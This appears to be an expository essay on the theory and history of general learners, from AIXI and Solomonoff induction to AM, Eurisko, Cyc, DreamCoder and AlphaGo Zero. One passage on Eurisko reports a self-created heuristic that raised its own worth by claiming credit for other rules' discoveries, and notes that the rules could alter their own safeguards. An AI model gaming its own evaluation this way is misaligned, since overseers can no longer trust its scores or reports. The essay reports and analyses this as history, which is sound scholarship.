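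Hutter called AIXI a mathematical solution of the AI problem. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can score higher than AIXI on this measure. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, but a rough approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter also expected that a robot controlled by AIXI would need a teacher at first to keep it from running out of battery.

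### The choice of machine

The formula leaves open the choice of universal machine *U*. A pattern that takes six bits to describe on one machine may take six thousand on another. The harm to prediction is limited, because any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so program lengths and the bound on mistakes change by no more than the length of the translator. But the translator can be long, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the error bounds are finite but arbitrarily large on any particular sequence.

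For an agent that acts, the harm can be permanent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how to construct, for any computable policy, such as doing nothing, an environment that seems normal while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has a very short program, so it might start with a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.005 for the ordinary mixture of all environments.

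AIXI then assigns a 99 per cent probability to disaster if it acts. With rewards between 0 and 1, acting is worth less than 0.01, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience never corrects the mistake, because an agent that does nothing can't find out whether acting would lead to disaster. A predictor is less vulnerable to this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it forecast, whereas an agent sees only the results of what it did.

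The same construction can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. It can also give almost any computable agent, even one that does nothing, a score close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter therefore concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine. They consider their bad machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

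Extra exploration helps, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes. But one agent whose guarantee holds for every machine has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. The one-line formula therefore contains more assumptions than it appears to, because the choice of machine also determines what the learner assumes.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

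The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no method that runs on a computer can do what Solomonoff's does. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a logic of induction, but his proof applies to every computable predictor. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The predictor will never learn this sequence.

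Take a predictor that counts. After *n* bits, of which *s* were 1s, it forecasts a 1 with probability (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If ties go to 1, the sequence begins like this:

| Bits so far | Forecast for a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The predictor never learns that the bits alternate. An obvious fix is to add a rule that whenever the last four bits alternate, the next one will too. The same recipe then produces 101001 over and over, and the improved predictor never learns that either. A third version could recognise this block, but it would fail on another sequence.

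A program that rewrites its own code faces the same limit. Its next forecast can be found by running it on the bits so far, since the run includes any changes it makes to itself. This applies even to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is useful. A contributor to the 2008 mailing-list thread *A model of RSI* called self-rewriting "only an illusion" because there is no real difference between program and data. Random choices do not help either. The recipe can calculate how likely each forecast is and pick the less likely bit, so the program will be right at most half the time on average.

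Keller, in *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, concludes from such arguments that general intelligence must go beyond algorithms, because every learning algorithm has systematic blind spots. Every learning algorithm does have them, but nobody has shown that people lack them. Keller's evidence is that people do mathematics and write programs, tasks for which no general algorithm exists. People solve only some of these problems, though, and an algorithm can do that too. A machine that could forecast a person's guesses could use Putnam's recipe to defeat that person.

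How much a blind spot matters also depends on which patterns the learner misses. The two predictors above missed patterns that a child would see. But a learner can be designed to pick up every pattern that some program can generate within a given time limit, so that it can fail only on sequences that take longer to compute. More computing power can raise that limit, but it can never remove the blind spots entirely.

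Putnam's result makes it hard to say what approximating Solomonoff's ideal would mean. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computable approximation behaves the same way as the ideal in the long run, and Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine. Some researchers have nevertheless suggested that language models approximate the ideal.

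Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested this by having 26 models with up to 35 billion parameters predict digits produced by small programs. They compared the models with a simple predictor that counts digits. By the theorem about mixtures, a mixture that gives this predictor a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than 3.3 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model 36.5. A smaller weight would allow a larger gap, and the gaps for the three best models did level off at 7 to 13 bits over 256 digits. Other models kept falling further behind, which no mixture containing the counting predictor would do.

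### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general learners. They state that, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learner does equally well on cases it has not seen. Suppose a learner has seen 0101 and must predict the next three bits. If all eight possible continuations are equally likely, any forecast, whether 010, 101 or 000, will get one and a half bits right on average.

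The assumption of equal weight produces this result. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this assumption makes the data seen so far worthless as evidence about the rest. The assumption also describes a world with almost no structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound under which at most one string in about a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise, in which there is nothing to learn. Ordinary text and photographs are full of regularities, and a preference for simple patterns is enough for learning when the data are simple.

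The theorem shows only that every usable learner must favour some patterns over others. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to study which data suit their learner's biases than to pursue a universal method.

### How much information a program can add

Another limit concerns information. If a program *f* turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*), then

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*,

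where *c* is a constant that depends on neither *x* nor *f*. The reason is simple. A description of the input and a description of the program, together with an instruction to run one on the other, already describe the output.

Suppose a program rewrites itself *n* times without any input. The original program and the number *n* are enough to reconstruct the latest version, and writing down *n* takes only a little more than log₂ *n* bits. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports Matt Mahoney's proof of this and infers that such programs could gain very little knowledge. After a million rewrites, the gain is little more than 20 bits, about enough to store three letters of text. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* discusses this kind of argument as a challenge to the idea of self-improving minds.

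The bound is much less restrictive for a learner that receives input, because *K*(*x*) can then grow without limit. A closed program that takes one step a second gains about 25 bits in a year. If it received one unpredictable bit every second, it could gain over 31 million without changing its own rules. A comment on the essay *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that an interpreter has a fixed complexity but can run programs of any complexity that arrive as data. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) similarly separates closed rewriters from systems that keep taking in what no fixed program could compute from their history. Such a system escapes the bound on closed programs if the information in that history grows faster than 2 log₂ *n*, which is a very slow rate.

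A record of coin tosses is also full of information in this sense, so input alone is not enough for a system to improve itself. Zenil and colleagues argue that a self-improving system needs something outside its current model that can prove the model wrong, such as an experiment, a measurement or a proof checker. A model trained only to reproduce its own output has no such check, so there is no reason to expect it to improve.

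The bound also does not account for computing time. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so a perfect player contains very little algorithmic information. A short program could find the best move by examining every possible continuation, but it would take far too long to run.

### Structure that computation creates

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar puzzle. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself. By the information bound, the trained network contains hardly more information than the short program that produced it, yet it takes megabytes to store and plays better than any person. The paper traces the puzzle to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing power.

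For data *X* and a time limit *T*, consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its forecasts. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that this observer can learn. The second term is what still looks random.

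They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because they could not distinguish the result from randomness. Under rule 54 they kept improving during training, and epiplexity was high. All three programs are equally short and did the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 produced much that a limited observer could learn.

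A model can even learn a skill that the source of its data never used. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The program had the whole table, so it didn't need to infer anything, but the model learned to infer the missing probabilities from the sequence.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, but that structure may not help with a given task. Epiplexity rose when models were trained on chess games with the final position placed before the moves, so that they had to work backwards. After further training, these models judged positions more accurately than models trained on the usual order, but they were no better at chess puzzles.

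The amount a learner has to store also depends on how much it can compute. Finzi and colleagues trained one kind of model to predict the outcome of rule 54 directly and another to work through the intermediate steps. With little compute, the direct model did better, and it stored more structure as compute increased, probably shortcuts based on shapes that move and collide. Above a certain level of compute, the step-by-step model did better and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because that model had learned the simple rule and had enough compute to run it. The researchers expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more compute should usually reveal more structure.

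## AM, Eurisko and Cyc

No computer can run AIXI, so anyone who builds a learning program must decide how much knowledge to give it at the start. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried two opposite approaches. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that began with a few simple ideas and looked for new mathematics by itself. He then built Eurisko, which could revise its own rules of thumb. From 1984 until his death in 2023 he led Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand.

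### How AM worked

In *AM*, his doctoral thesis at Stanford, Lenat (1976) describes a program with 115 concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. He chose concepts that a four-year-old might have, such as set, list and equality, and left out numbers and proof. The heuristics were those of a trained mathematician. One was to loosen the definition of a concept that has very few examples. Another was to take any operation on two things of the same kind and use the same thing for both, which turns multiplication into squaring.

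AM stored each concept as a frame, a form with about 25 standard headings that Lenat called facets, including the concept's definition, examples, generalizations and worth. Most facets were blank at first, and all AM did was fill them in and check them. *AM's Knowledge* (1976), a version of one of the thesis chapters, explains that the fixed list of facets made it obvious which parts of a concept AM had yet to explore. Lenat did not let AM add new facets, because it would have needed new heuristics to fill them in.

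With a few hundred concepts there were about 4,000 blanks to fill, and each took ten or twenty seconds of computing. AM therefore kept an agenda, a list of tasks in order of priority. It took the top task, ran the heuristics that applied to it and went back to the agenda. A heuristic could fill in a facet, create a concept or propose another task, and each proposal came with reasons that had ratings from 0 to 1,000. AM combined the ratings *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on as follows:

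priority = √(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

Here *A*, *F* and *C* are the worths of the type of action, the facet and the concept, and the program capped the first factor at 1. Lenat's example is the task of checking the examples of primes, which has four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, so the first factor is 0.648. The worths are 100 for checking, 700 for examples and 800 for primes, so the second factor is 630 and the priority is 408. The program also used the priority to set the task's budget, about 41 seconds of computing.

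Other heuristics adjusted the worth of a concept as AM learned more about it. *AM's Heuristics* (1978) lists the rules in English. One raises a concept's worth when AM reaches it by a second route, and another marks a concept as boring if several attempts to find examples produce only a couple. A third makes an object interesting if it is almost the only one of its kind with no interesting features.

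The exact numbers mattered less than one might expect. When Lenat gave all the starting concepts the same worth, AM made mostly the same discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long. Picking at random from the top 20 tasks also slowed it by a factor of three. But when he kept every proposed task and picked at random from the whole agenda, AM slowed at least a hundredfold.

### From sets to prime numbers

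The thesis lists 256 tasks from one of AM's best runs. These are the main steps on the way to prime numbers:

| Task | What AM did | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 41–42 | Found few examples of equality, so loosened the definition | "Same size" |
| 44 | Looked for a standard form shared by all collections of the same size | Numbers |
| 45–47 | Applied the pooling of two collections to numbers | Addition |
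| 57 | Replaced each member of one collection with a copy of another | Multiplication |
| 90 | Ran multiplication backwards | All the ways to factor a number |
| 144 | Pooled the factors | Divisors |
| 149 | Looked for numbers with very few divisors | Primes |
| 177–181 | Kept only the factorings made up of primes | Unique factorization |

In the first step, AM tested equality on randomly chosen pairs and found that it almost never held, so the heuristic about rare concepts led it to look for a looser version. AM's definitions were short programs in Lisp, a programming language built around lists. To test whether two lists are equal, such a program compares their first elements and then applies the same test to the rest of each list. AM produced one version without the comparison of first elements, which only checks whether both lists run out at the same time, and therefore whether they have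 the same length. It produced another without the test on the rest of the lists, which only checks whether they start with the same element. It also produced some useless versions.

AM then had two relations, "equal" and "same size", and a heuristic for linking them. It searched for a way to transform collections so that any two of the same size would become equal. It did this by replacing every element with the same mark, T, and ignoring the order. A set of three animals and a list of three colours both become (T T T). These rows of marks behave like numbers, and the person watching the run renamed them "Numbers". Combining (T T) and (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which is addition.

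Running multiplication backwards on 12 gives 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM got from such factorizations to primes with a heuristic that looks for extreme cases, the inputs for which an operation gives an unusually small or large result. It defined the sets of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. No number has zero divisors, and only 1 has one. All the numbers AM found with three divisors were squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. Because of this unexpected link, AM raised the worth of the numbers with two divisors, which are the primes. It later observed that every number it tried could be written as a product of primes in exactly one way. It could not prove this, because it had no concept of proof.

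Lenat wrote that AM made these discoveries without help, but the list of tasks shows that the user had to give AM faster procedures for square roots, factoring and divisors. People also supplied the names, which make the results look more like textbook mathematics than AM's own labels did.

### Where AM stalled

A typical run took about an hour of computing time and ended with around 300 concepts. Lenat judged some 25 of the new ones to be real finds, another 100 acceptable and about 60 worthless. One worthless concept was the operation of composing composition with itself, which AM kept repeating until Lenat added a rule against such loops. Almost everything of value was already known. This included numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined in 1915, although AM's study of them seemed new.

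The runs ended because the computer ran out of memory, but by then AM was already getting worse. Its heuristics suited the concepts it started with, and as it moved on to numbers and primes it had to rely on rules about objects in general. It needed new heuristics about numbers but had almost no way to make them. In one of the few exceptions, a rule added a note to the concept of primes that conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division would probably be useful. AM used this note to rate unique factorization highly. It also rated Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as "cute but useless".

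Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight", since people learn which methods work in a field by working in it. This makes them hard to classify as either machinery or contents. AM used them to form concepts, so they were part of its learning machinery, but a mathematician learns them from experience, which makes them contents. AM could add to its concepts but hardly at all to its heuristics, and it stalled when the heuristics no longer fitted the concepts.

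When Lenat removed the concept of equality, AM never reached numbers and spent its time on dull facts about kinds of list. Adding about twenty geometric concepts led it to similar triangles without any new heuristics. The heuristics were therefore fairly general, but they depended heavily on the concepts AM was given.

### Ritchie and Hanna's criticism

In 1984 Ritchie and Hanna published *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, a close reading of Lenat's thesis. They found that his descriptions of the program did not always agree with one another, and that some important steps depended on code he had barely explained. One of their main examples was AM's route to numbers, where the heuristic linking "equal" and "same size" looked as if it had been written for that discovery. If so, Lenat had indirectly built numbers into the program.

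Lenat knew of the danger, and wrote in his thesis that a rule useful for only one discovery would merely encode it, and that he would rather lose the discovery than add such a rule. But readers found it hard to check whether he had kept to this, and the published list of heuristics shows why. Under one rule, AM finds examples by "symbolically instantiating" a definition, a phrase that covers a collection of programming tricks. Another rule generates examples by reversing definitions, using methods that Lenat considered too specialised to describe.

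Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, yet no automated super-mathematicians followed. But he credited Lenat with trying to explain what had gone wrong, which was unusual in a field where researchers tended to leave their programs alone after a few impressive examples.

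In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM owed much of its success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. AM made new concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Because Lisp grew out of mathematical ideas about functions, a small change to a program for one mathematical concept often gives a program for another. For example, half of the test for whether two lists are equal turned out to test whether they have the same length. In most other languages and subjects, such changes would nearly always produce nonsense.

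On this answer, part of the criticism is correct, because much of AM's power came from Lisp, the language in which it wrote its concepts, rather than from its heuristics or agenda. Lisp made some ideas short and easy to reach and others long and hard to reach, as the choice of universal machine does for AIXI.

### Eurisko

Lenat's first remedy was to have AM explore heuristics as another subject. This failed because AM's heuristics were long pieces of Lisp, and Lisp suits heuristics less well than it suits mathematics. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that a small change to a useful heuristic almost always produced a useless one. He therefore designed a new language in which each heuristic was a frame with dozens of slots. Separate slots held a quick test of whether the rule might apply, a more careful test, the actions to take and the rule's record so far. Changing one slot then usually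 produced another meaningful rule.

Eurisko could apply heuristics to both concepts and other heuristics. It could also create new kinds of slot, which AM could not do because its list of facets was fixed. Even the loop that chose and carried out tasks was an object in Eurisko's memory, so the program could in principle rewrite it. In practice, every such rewrite introduced bugs, which Lenat attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

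The most general methods in Eurisko's hierarchy of rules, such as generating candidates and testing them, seldom produced anything useful. Lenat found it more efficient to devise a specific heuristic for each new situation. Eurisko therefore depended on having the right specific rules, and people still supplied many of them.

Eurisko's best-known test was a war game called *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, weapons, fuel and speed. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and Eurisko then designed fleets and tested them in simulated battles. For example, it found that enough armour would make a ship immune to energy guns. Ships that carried these guns kept losing, and Eurisko lowered the guns' worth rating from 500 to 100. It then derived a rule that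 a weapon which cannot hit anything at one range is not worth carrying in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although it did not describe the main problem with energy guns.

Most human players built a balanced fleet with some large, fast ships. Eurisko's 1981 entry relied on a mass of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. It won the national tournament, although nobody involved with the program had played the game before. The organisers' rule changes then removed most of the fleet's advantages, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new design.

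Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for these victories and Eurisko 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won without the other. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he went through the program's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The tournaments therefore show that Lenat and Eurisko together could find strategies that experienced players had missed, but they are much weaker evidence of what Eurisko could have learned by itself.

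Eurisko also showed what can happen when a program can change the rules it uses to evaluate itself. One of the heuristics it created quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not see why it was so valuable. Whenever another rule produced a valuable result, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were hard to write because the rules could change any code, including the safeguards. Lenat's team eventually moved a small part of the program to where the rules could not change it. Although Eurisko was designed to revise everything, it needed this fixed core to keep its scores meaningful. The same problem has returned with recent self-modifying agents.

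### Cyc

Lenat concluded that AM and Eurisko learned slowly because they knew too little. He thought people learn at the fringe of what they already know, by relating each new thing to something familiar, so a program that knows almost nothing has little to relate new things to. He therefore believed that the way to build a strong learner was to give it a great deal of knowledge first. The economist Robin Hanson later defended this idea.

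Cyc began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. The project moved to a separate company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. Its staff wrote down things that everyone knows and encyclopedias therefore leave out, such as that people who die stay dead, or that you have to be awake to eat. They wrote these facts in a formal language based on logic so that a program could combine them. In one demonstration, a request for a picture of someone happy retrieved a photograph captioned "A man watching his daughter learn to walk". The caption does not mention happiness, but Cyc inferred it from rules about parents, children and what makes people happy.

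With so many facts in one system, some conflicted, such as that vampires do not exist and that Dracula is a vampire. The staff therefore divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts, each of which had to be consistent only within itself. Reasoning was also slow, because a general method of deduction has to search through an enormous number of combinations. Over the years the staff added more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, each of which handled one kind of question quickly.

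In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The plan was to enter knowledge by hand for about ten years. By the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading, with people as tutors, and would then begin to make its own discoveries. It never reached the point where reading could replace entering knowledge by hand.

The most thorough recent assessment is Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc: Obituary for the Greatest Monument to Logical AGI* (2025). Liu estimates that building Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions took about 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Cycorp survived for decades on government and commercial contracts, but Liu finds that its products did about as well as other systems built from hand-written rules and showed no sign of progress towards general intelligence. Outsiders have little other evidence, because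 the company kept most of the system private and published few results on standard tests. Lenat still defended the approach in a paper written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shortly before his death. He argued that Cyc could explain every step of its reasoning, and that language models would be more trustworthy if they worked with such a system.

Cyc's failure counts against typing in knowledge as separate logical statements, but it does not prove that contents matter less than learning machinery. Language models also depend on an enormous stock of common knowledge, probably far larger than Cyc's, and they get it by training on text. Cyc left Lenat's original claim, that a learner with more knowledge learns faster, largely untested because it never had a learner strong enough to use its knowledge.

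### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, addresses the problem that stopped AM. It writes programs and adds useful pieces of them to a library for use in later programs. The procedure that builds the library is fixed. Unlike AM, DreamCoder does not need hand-written rules about what is interesting, because people give it tasks, each with examples of the correct output, and a concept is valuable if it helps to solve them.

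The system repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. While awake, it searches for a program that solves each task. A neural network looks at the examples and estimates which functions in the library are likely to be useful, and the search tries the most probable combinations first.
2. In the first sleep phase, it compares the programs it has found and looks for parts they share. It adds a shared part to the library if this makes the library and all the programs, taken together, shorter.
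3. In the second sleep phase, it trains the neural network. Some of the training examples are tasks it has already solved. Others are "dreams", for which it puts together random programs from the library, runs them and asks the network to work out from the results which program produced them.

In one of the paper's examples, DreamCoder has to double every number in a list for one task and subtract one from every number for another. At the start it has no function that works through a whole list. Its first solution doubles the first number and then applies the same procedure to the rest of the list until nothing is left. Its second solution is the same except that it subtracts one instead of doubling. DreamCoder then turns the part the two solutions share into a new function, "do *f* to every element", where *f* can be any operation. Programmers call this function "map".

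Suppose the common part takes ten symbols and each operation takes three. Written out in full, the two programs take 26 symbols. With the new function, the library entry takes ten symbols and each program takes four (one for the function's name and three for the operation), for a total of 18. Every later program of this kind takes four symbols instead of 13.

Unlike byte-pair encoding, DreamCoder can form patterns that contain variables. It can also find a part that programs share even when that part is not visible in the programs as written. It does this by considering many equivalent ways to write each program. In one case, it stored as many as 10¹⁴ of these in a graph with about a million nodes.

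Library functions can build on one another. In one experiment with lists, DreamCoder learned a function that keeps only the elements that pass a test. It used this to build a function that finds the largest element, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the *n*th largest element for each *n* in turn. Written using only the functions DreamCoder started with, the same program would need 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

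They tested the system in eight areas, including drawing, building towers of blocks and editing text. Given ten minutes for each of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved 3.7 per cent before training and 79.6 per cent afterwards. In another test, it received data generated by 60 laws and formulas from physics, along with basic arithmetic and functions for handling lists. After eight cycles it had found 93 per cent of the laws and formulas, partly because it had first learned the operations of vector algebra. Versions without the library or without the dreams solved fewer tasks overall.

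In a further experiment, the researchers gave DreamCoder 20 simple programming exercises and little more than the basic operations of 1959 Lisp. It rediscovered several standard list-processing functions, including "map", but used about a year of processor time, spread over 64 processors. General functions emerged without heuristics written to produce them, which addresses one worry about AM. But the system still depended on a suitable language. People chose the starting functions for each area and the tasks to practise on, and a concept can enter the library only if the system first solves some tasks without it.

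Stitch (Bowers and colleagues, 2023), a later system, searches for shared parts a thousand to ten thousand times faster than DreamCoder's method and uses about a hundredth of the memory, while building libraries of similar or better quality. LILO (Grand and colleagues, 2023) combines Stitch with a language model, which proposes programs and then writes a readable name and description for each new function. LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder in tests on text editing, drawing and questions about simple scenes.

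Other researchers have let language models write and store the library functions. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined two such systems for mathematics and found that they hardly ever reused the functions they had stored. Most of the improvement came from giving the model more chances to correct its answers or to compare several attempts. DreamCoder is less prone to this failure because it normally adds a function to its library only if the function shortens several programs.

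## AlphaGo Zero and the debate over architecture and content

In late 2008, on a blog they shared, the economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's view that knowledge must come first against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their main dispute was whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". The answer depended on whether a powerful mind needs only a few insights, the last of which a small team might find, or millions of separate pieces, which no team is likely to assemble alone.

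*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. In 2008 Hanson described the human inheritance as "mostly steadily accumulating modular 'content'", built up by evolution, farming and industry, with an occasional change of architecture. Yudkowsky thought a mind's intelligence lay in its ability to learn, regardless of what it already knew. He considered that ability mostly a matter of architecture, and wrote that "architecture is mostly about deep insights". By architecture they meant the whole learning machinery, not just the layout of a network.

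In the live debate, Hanson compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because he thought a city is good mainly for the many people already in it doing many specific things. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people but contribute nothing to science, so a small difference in architecture must matter a great deal. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights to understand intelligence. Hanson thought that people had pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture, and he saw no reason to expect many more gains of that kind.

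They also drew the line between architecture and content in different places. Hanson said that he would call a million little improvements content, even if Yudkowsky called them architecture. His "content" therefore included small pieces of machinery, such as special-purpose algorithms, as well as knowledge. This makes his view harder to test, but the two men did expect different things:

| | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
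|---|---|---|
| Where progress comes from | Many small contributions, and cheaper computing | A few deep insights |
| Human knowledge | AI systems must take over a great deal of it | A well-designed learner needs little data and can quickly read the rest |
| Sharing between AI projects | Designs converge, so systems can trade parts | Designs differ, so improvements mostly stay where they arose |
| Who pulls ahead | The economy as a whole | Possibly one project |

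### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

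AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs:

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

The input *s* is the position on the board and its recent history. The first output, *p*, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, *v*, is a forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value of 0.5 means a 75 per cent chance of winning.

Before each move the program looks ahead with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies. For every move *a* it has considered in a position, it records the network's probability *P*(*a*), the number of times it has tried the move, *N*(*a*), and the average value of the positions that followed, *Q*(*a*). It then repeats these steps 1,600 times:

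1. Starting from the current position, keep choosing the move with the highest *Q*(*a*) + *k* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)), where *N* is the total number of tries in that position and *k* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and ask the network for its *p* and *v*.
3. Go back along the path, add one to each count and update each average with the new *v*.

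Suppose only two moves, A and B, are possible. The network gives A a probability of 80 per cent and B 20 per cent, but the positions after A have an average value of 0.1 and those after B 0.5. With *k* = 1, about 1,520 of the 1,600 tries go to B and 80 to A. The program turns these counts into new probabilities, called *π*, of 5 per cent for A and 95 per cent for B, which correct the network's original ones.

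The program uses such corrections to train the network. It plays both sides of a game, choosing its moves from *π*, and the rules determine the winner. For each position, *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error in the forecast of the result. In the example, if the network had valued the position at 0.1 and the player to move won, this term would be 0.81. The second term, summed over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. It is 1.54 at first in the example and would fall to 0.20 if the network learned to give A 5 per cent and B 95 per cent. The third term penalises large weights, which helps prevent the network from merely memorising its games.

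A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. The rules of Go, not the network, determine who wins each game, so training does more than reinforce the network's existing evaluations. As further safeguards, random noise lets the search try any move, and a new network generates training games only after winning more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match against the best one so far.

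### Results of the training

The first run began with random weights and lasted about three days, in which the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and kind of network, but it had started from human games and used hand-designed features.

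Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves of strong human players. This network played better at first and predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day and ended up stronger.

Changes to the machinery made a large difference too. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. With the training games held constant, replacing the older network layout with a newer one from image recognition added over 600 points. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the gain in power and efficiency mainly to the change of algorithm.

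But AlphaGo Zero's strength depended on both its search machinery and what its network had learned. With the search switched off, the trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With the search on, its rating was 5,185. Earlier programs that combined tree search with hand-written knowledge had reached only strong amateur level.

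What AlphaGo Zero learned resembled human knowledge in some ways. After three hours of training, it played like a beginner, focusing greedily on capturing stones. By 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it learned "ladders", long chases across the board that human players learn near the start, only late in training.

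Learning this way also took a great deal of play and computation. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, one machine would have needed about twelve years to play them. The finished program could play on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, but training it took far more hardware, and Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that Google's immense computing power was still key.

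### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero had some knowledge built in, even though it learned "without human knowledge". It had a perfect simulator of the rules, which let it look ahead without error, and a list of the legal moves in every position. Its designers matched the network's input to the grid of the board, used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected, and tuned the search settings in a preliminary run. Silver and colleagues list most of these as things someone would have to replace for another game.

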